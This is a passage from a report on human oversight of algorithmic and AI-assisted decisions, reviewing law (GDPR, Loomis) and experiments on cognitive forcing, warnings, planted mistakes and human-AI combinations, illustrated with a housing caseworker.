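| GDPR after SCHUFA | Probably automated, because the recommendation determines the outcome |
| UK general rule | Automated, because she doesn't consider the files |
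| UK rule for intelligence services | Not automated, because she could have rejected each one |
| *Loomis* | Probably acceptable, if she states the other reasons |

### Green's criticism and the reply

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government software. He argues that they share two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, such as spotting wrong outputs and correcting for bias. Second, the policies make faulty tools look acceptable, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the person who has the final say. The agency and the software company can also blame that person when something goes wrong.

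The evidence on wrong recommendations supports the first part of this argument in many settings, but not all. The Dutch participants, for example, overrode an algorithm when they had contradicting evidence in front of them. The second part is harder to test, because nobody can observe which tools agencies would have abandoned if they could not promise human review. *Loomis* does fit the second part, since the court listed serious doubts about COMPAS but still allowed its use, partly because the judge remained free to depart from it.

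Defenders of human decisions can reply that a responsible person is valuable even if she misses many errors, because an applicant needs someone who can hear an appeal, give reasons and be liable for the result. That person can also change her mind when new evidence arrives, such as a rent receipt. The ICO quotes EU guidance under which the reviewer must assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the applicant provides.

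This is a good argument for having a person handle the appeal, but a weaker one for having a person approve the software's recommendation first. Article 22 and the UK's new rules provide for human intervention after an automated decision, so an office can offer it without naming a person as the initial decision-maker. Claiming that a person made the decision may leave the applicant worse off, because these rights apply only if the decision was automated. Liability doesn't require a human decision-maker either. The Dutch authority fined Uber for decisions that it found no person had made. A caseworker can also give a reason for a refusal without being able to explain why the software recommended it, and the CJEU was concerned about that missing explanation.

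Appeals help only the people who use them. If software wrongly refuses 100 applicants and 20 of them appeal, even a perfect appeals process corrects only 20 refusals. A caseworker who reads every file could help the other 80, who may not know that anything went wrong. The case for having a person review files at the start therefore depends on whether she catches mistakes. Before agencies adopt a tool, Green would require them to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that staff can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would then review both claims.

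## Ways of presenting advice that change how far people follow it

If an agency has to show that its staff can catch the software's mistakes, as Green proposes, it can change how the software presents advice as well as how it trains staff. The software could have the caseworker enter her own view before it shows a recommendation, or it could present the evidence without a recommendation. Researchers have tested several such designs. A design that makes people reject more wrong advice may also make them reject more correct advice, so a fair test has to measure both.

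### Judging first and seeing the advice afterwards

Delaying a recommendation can keep it from becoming a person's starting point. Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before they can accept a recommendation.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos ran an early test in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 US adults photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice, which named the wrong ingredient for a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered before seeing the advice, clicked a button to see it, or waited 30 seconds for it.

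| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced the number of people who followed wrong advice, but people with forcing still did much worse on those meals than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Forcing raised accuracy by 19 points on the meals where the AI was wrong, but the averages imply that it lowered accuracy on the other meals to about 67%, from about 72% when participants saw the advice at once. At those rates, forcing would lower overall accuracy if the AI were wrong less than about a fifth of the time. This threshold is rough, because small changes in the averages would move it.

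Professionals responded less strongly. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, while the other eight made their own diagnoses before seeing it and could then revise them. The AI put a red triangle beside any finding it rated at least 60% likely. The first group reported 71% of the marked findings, and the second group reported 65%. Nearly all of the gap came from findings that were not critical to the animal's health.

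Radiologists who diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's output took about three minutes an image, as did those who saw it from the start. But those who diagnosed first then largely ignored the AI, changing only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that conflicted with it. The AI alone was 94% accurate, compared with 91% for radiologists who saw its output from the start and 90% for those who diagnosed first. The experiment had too few radiologists to reliably detect differences of this size.

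Newer AI systems further weaken the case for judging first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a randomised trial in which 70 US physicians assessed written cases drawn from real patients with an assistant based on GPT-4. One group could use the assistant from the start. The other group wrote their own assessment first, then pasted it into the assistant, which compared it with its own and pointed out disagreements. The AI-first group scored 85% and the judge-first group 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The judge-first group had scored 75% before consulting the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for treatment, the AI-first group did about 9% better (95% interval 1% to 16%). They were also slightly faster, taking 631 seconds a case against 688, though this could also be due to chance.

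The trial's transcripts also suggested that the physician's answer affected the assistant's analysis, even though the assistant had instructions to analyse each case before considering that answer. An office that wants two independent opinions should therefore have the software finish its analysis before staff enter their own opinions.

The order also matters when the AI only summarises. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four products after reading an AI summary and customer reviews. The summary influenced them more if they read it first, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Participants consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. A caseworker who reads the applicant's documents before the software's summary would probably be less influenced by it, but she would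 lose most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The designs failed particularly for people who don't enjoy demanding thinking, who may be the most likely to accept a recommendation without reading it.

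### Evidence without a recommendation

Software can also help people examine a case without telling them what to conclude. Benk and Miller compared this approach with ordinary recommendations in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. They asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a set of 16 words, some of them misleading, contained a particular theme. The AI's answers, which GPT-4 had produced in advance, were right 70% of the time.

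One group had no AI. Three groups saw a recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The last group had "hypothesis-driven" support, which let them explore the evidence and its uncertainty but recommended nothing.

Overall accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups. To see whether they reached their answers differently, Benk and Miller used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two kinds of case apart from how much evidence they need before they say yes. If H is the share of real themes a person detects and F is the share of false themes she accepts, then:

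d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the person tells the cases apart better. A positive c means she needs strong evidence before saying yes, and a negative c means she says yes readily.

Suppose two caseworkers each check 100 forged applications and 100 genuine ones:

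| | Caseworker A | Caseworker B |
|---|---|---|
| Forged applications she flags | 51 | 85 |
| Genuine applications she flags | 15 | 49 |
| Correct decisions out of 200 | 136 | 136 |
| d′ | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| c | 0.5 | −0.5 |

A and B are equally accurate, but A misses 49 forgeries and B wrongly flags 49 honest applicants. An office that measured only accuracy would not see this difference.

In the experiment, people without AI were very cautious, with a c of about 1.16. A recommendation alone lowered c by 0.19, one with an explanation by 0.34, and one with the exploration tool by 0.21. Hypothesis-driven support lowered it by only 0.09, which could be chance. The standard error of each estimate was about 0.06, so the advantage of hypothesis-driven support is fairly clear over a recommendation with an explanation but uncertain over a recommendation alone.

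A lower threshold isn't always worse, though Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias. If real and false themes are equally common and both errors are equally bad, the best value of c is zero, so the recommendations moved these very cautious people in a useful direction. The shift would do harm where a false accusation is much worse than a missed case, as in their example of forensic analysts identifying suspects.

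Participants given hypothesis-driven support also took longer, averaging 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. If the ratio were the same in a benefits office, staff who now spend 30 hours a week reviewing would spend about 50.

### Several options, or arguments on both sides

According to the selective-recall explanation of anchoring, people shown a single recommendation tend to look for reasons it might be right. In 2023 Tim Miller proposed a remedy called evaluative AI, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes as giving evidence for and against each possible outcome instead of recommending one. For the housing application, the screen would show the evidence for an award and for a refusal, and the caseworker would weigh them.

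Benk and Miller's results suggest that adding alternatives to a recommendation has much less effect than removing the recommendation. Participants who could explore other interpretations alongside a recommendation lowered their threshold about as much as those who saw only the recommendation.

Options from one source can also share a mistake. The AI in the meal experiment offered four replacements each time, all for the same ingredient, so when it picked the wrong ingredient, all four were wrong and a longer list would not have helped. Everett and colleagues also tried to broaden physicians' thinking by having their assistant give five possible diagnoses where the task asked for three. They did not compare it with an assistant that gave one, so the trial can't show whether the longer list helped.

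### Active choice and the effort of rejecting

A preselected answer makes it hard to tell a decision from inaction. In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, the radiologists' form started the likelihood of every finding at 0%, and about three-quarters of the estimates stayed there. Most of those zeros were probably right, since only about 7% of the findings were present, but the researchers could not tell whether a radiologist had ruled a finding out or skipped it. Requiring an entry for every finding (active choice) would have settled this, but each radiologist would have had to enter 1,320 estimates.

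None of these experiments compared a preselected AI recommendation with an otherwise identical screen with nothing selected, so the evidence on active choice comes mostly from pensions and organ donation. Active choice removes the default but not the recommendation, because a caseworker choosing between two unselected buttons still sees the AI's recommendation to refuse above them.

There is better evidence on how the effort of rejecting advice affects whether people follow it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. They required only some participants to supply the correct figure when they marked one as wrong. These participants corrected fewer figures and accepted more wrong ones than the others. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who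 had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier detected errors more reliably and were more accurate.

This supports the calculation for the caseworker who must explain each rejection. It also counts against a proposal by Fogliato and colleagues that radiologists should write down their reasons when they disagree with the AI on a critical finding. The requirement might improve their reasons, but it would probably make them disagree less often.

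An office could make accepting a recommendation take as much effort as rejecting it by requiring a reason for both. At ten minutes a reason, a caseworker with 60 files a day would spend ten hours on explanations alone. Letting her reject a recommendation with one click and having a colleague work out the correct decision would take less staff time, but the office would lose her account of what was wrong.

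Making recommendations easier to check would also help. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task from scratch.

### Warnings that the AI may be wrong

A warning targets people's belief that the software is reliable, and it is easy to add. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified images of tissue as positive or negative for an invented disease, according to whether most cells were dark or light. An AI advised them on 60 images and was wrong on ten, always on the same kind of image, in which one colour had a narrow majority. They then classified 25 images without the AI.

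| Participants | What they read beforehand | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on similar images after the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, 175 students | 20% of the advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| | 80% of the advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2, 198 people online | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| | No warning | 30% | 28% |
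| Experiment 3, 243 people online | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| | Warning, but no AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

In the second experiment, the general warning reduced errors by almost half. In the third, which repeated the second with an extra group, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was giving advice. People who never had the AI made very few errors, so the AI caused most of the mistakes in the other groups, whether or not people were warned.

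Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning in the third experiment protected people after the AI was removed, because warned participants then did about as well as those who had never used it. This conclusion is tentative because warned and unwarned participants did not differ detectably at that stage. The advantage of "20% wrong" over "80% correct" could also be due to chance.

In the first experiment, participants who read nothing about accuracy estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%. Yet they had followed much of its wrong advice. They knew roughly how often it was wrong but did not use this to work out when it was wrong. A notice on the caseworker's screen would have the same weakness, because it would appear on every file, including those where the software was right.

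The warnings did not noticeably affect accuracy on images where the AI was right, at least in the first experiment. Adding them therefore has little downside, but a provider relying on them to meet Article 14 of the EU's AI Act could not expect them to work consistently.

### Planted mistakes

An office can also deliberately insert wrong recommendations to test whether reviewers notice them, as Anthropic did with its testers. Planted mistakes might also make reviewers more attentive, because they raise the chance that any given recommendation is wrong. With the figures used earlier for the caseworker who must explain rejections, reading a file is worth her time only if she expects more than 8% of recommendations to be wrong. If 5% are wrong and the office replaces four in every 100 recommendations with planted mistakes, the share rises to about 9%, and she has a reason to read. This works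 only if she can't tell which mistakes are planted and cares as much about missing those as about missing real ones.

This would take a lot of work. She would spend about 400 minutes reading 100 files and another 90 minutes explaining her rejections, and she would catch about five real mistakes. The office would also have to correct any planted refusal that she missed before it reached the applicant.

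Planted mistakes could also make people too suspicious. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people followed an AI's advice less after seeing it fail early on, but they warn that a bad first impression can make people too reluctant to use the AI. There is therefore much better evidence that planted mistakes can measure attention than that they can maintain it.

### When weakening the AI's influence makes decisions worse

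The value of these designs depends partly on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems they covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

People with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23). The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person (g = −0.54), and better than either alone when the person was better than the AI (g = 0.46).

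In one study that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone at spotting fake hotel reviews, but better than either alone at classifying birds. For the reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. For the birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This hypothesis fits the mammography study, where experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more often than less experienced ones.

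An update suggests that generative AI has not changed the pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second comparison rests on only 171 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. The researchers checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, so mistakes by the agents could have affected the averages.

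A design that makes people rely less on the AI will therefore often reduce accuracy on decisions where the AI is usually right. As AI systems improve, a design like cognitive forcing is more likely to fall below the break-even point implied by the meal experiment. An office might still accept lower accuracy if it wants staff to keep their skills, or if the AI's rare mistakes are much more harmful than the ones people make.

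A more selective approach weakens the AI's influence only in some cases. Fogliato and colleagues suggest using the AI's confidence to decide whether people see its advice before or after making their own judgment. This would not protect the applicant whose rent receipt arrived that morning, because the software may still record the receipt as missing with full confidence. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of the work. In the housing office, the caseworker could check which documents had arrived while the software calculated the award. But the finding is a correlation across experiments, and other features of those experiments may explain it.

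### What has been tested in real workplaces

The strongest evidence from real decisions is on the difference between showing people a prediction and recommending an action. In Kentucky, adding a recommendation to unchanged risk scores changed judges' decisions. An agency that shows its staff only a score can therefore expect to influence them less, but it can't assume that they will make better decisions.

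The field evidence on active choice comes from pension plans, not AI advice. Evidence from the Polish and Swedish employment offices on the effort of rejecting a recommendation shows how staff behaved under particular rules, but neither office randomised those rules. Wisconsin requires written warnings with COMPAS scores, but this requirement doesn't show that judges heed them.

The trials that had people judge first, gave hypothesis-driven support or showed warnings used written cases, stored images or puzzles. The trial by Everett and colleagues came closest to practice, with physicians who worked for about an hour. The online experiments mostly lasted between 10 and 35 minutes. For half an hour, a caseworker might answer carefully before seeing the software's advice, but after six months they might enter anything just to reach the next screen. This is a reasonable worry, because Anthropic's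 testers refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. Only trials that last for months could show how much of each design's effect remains.
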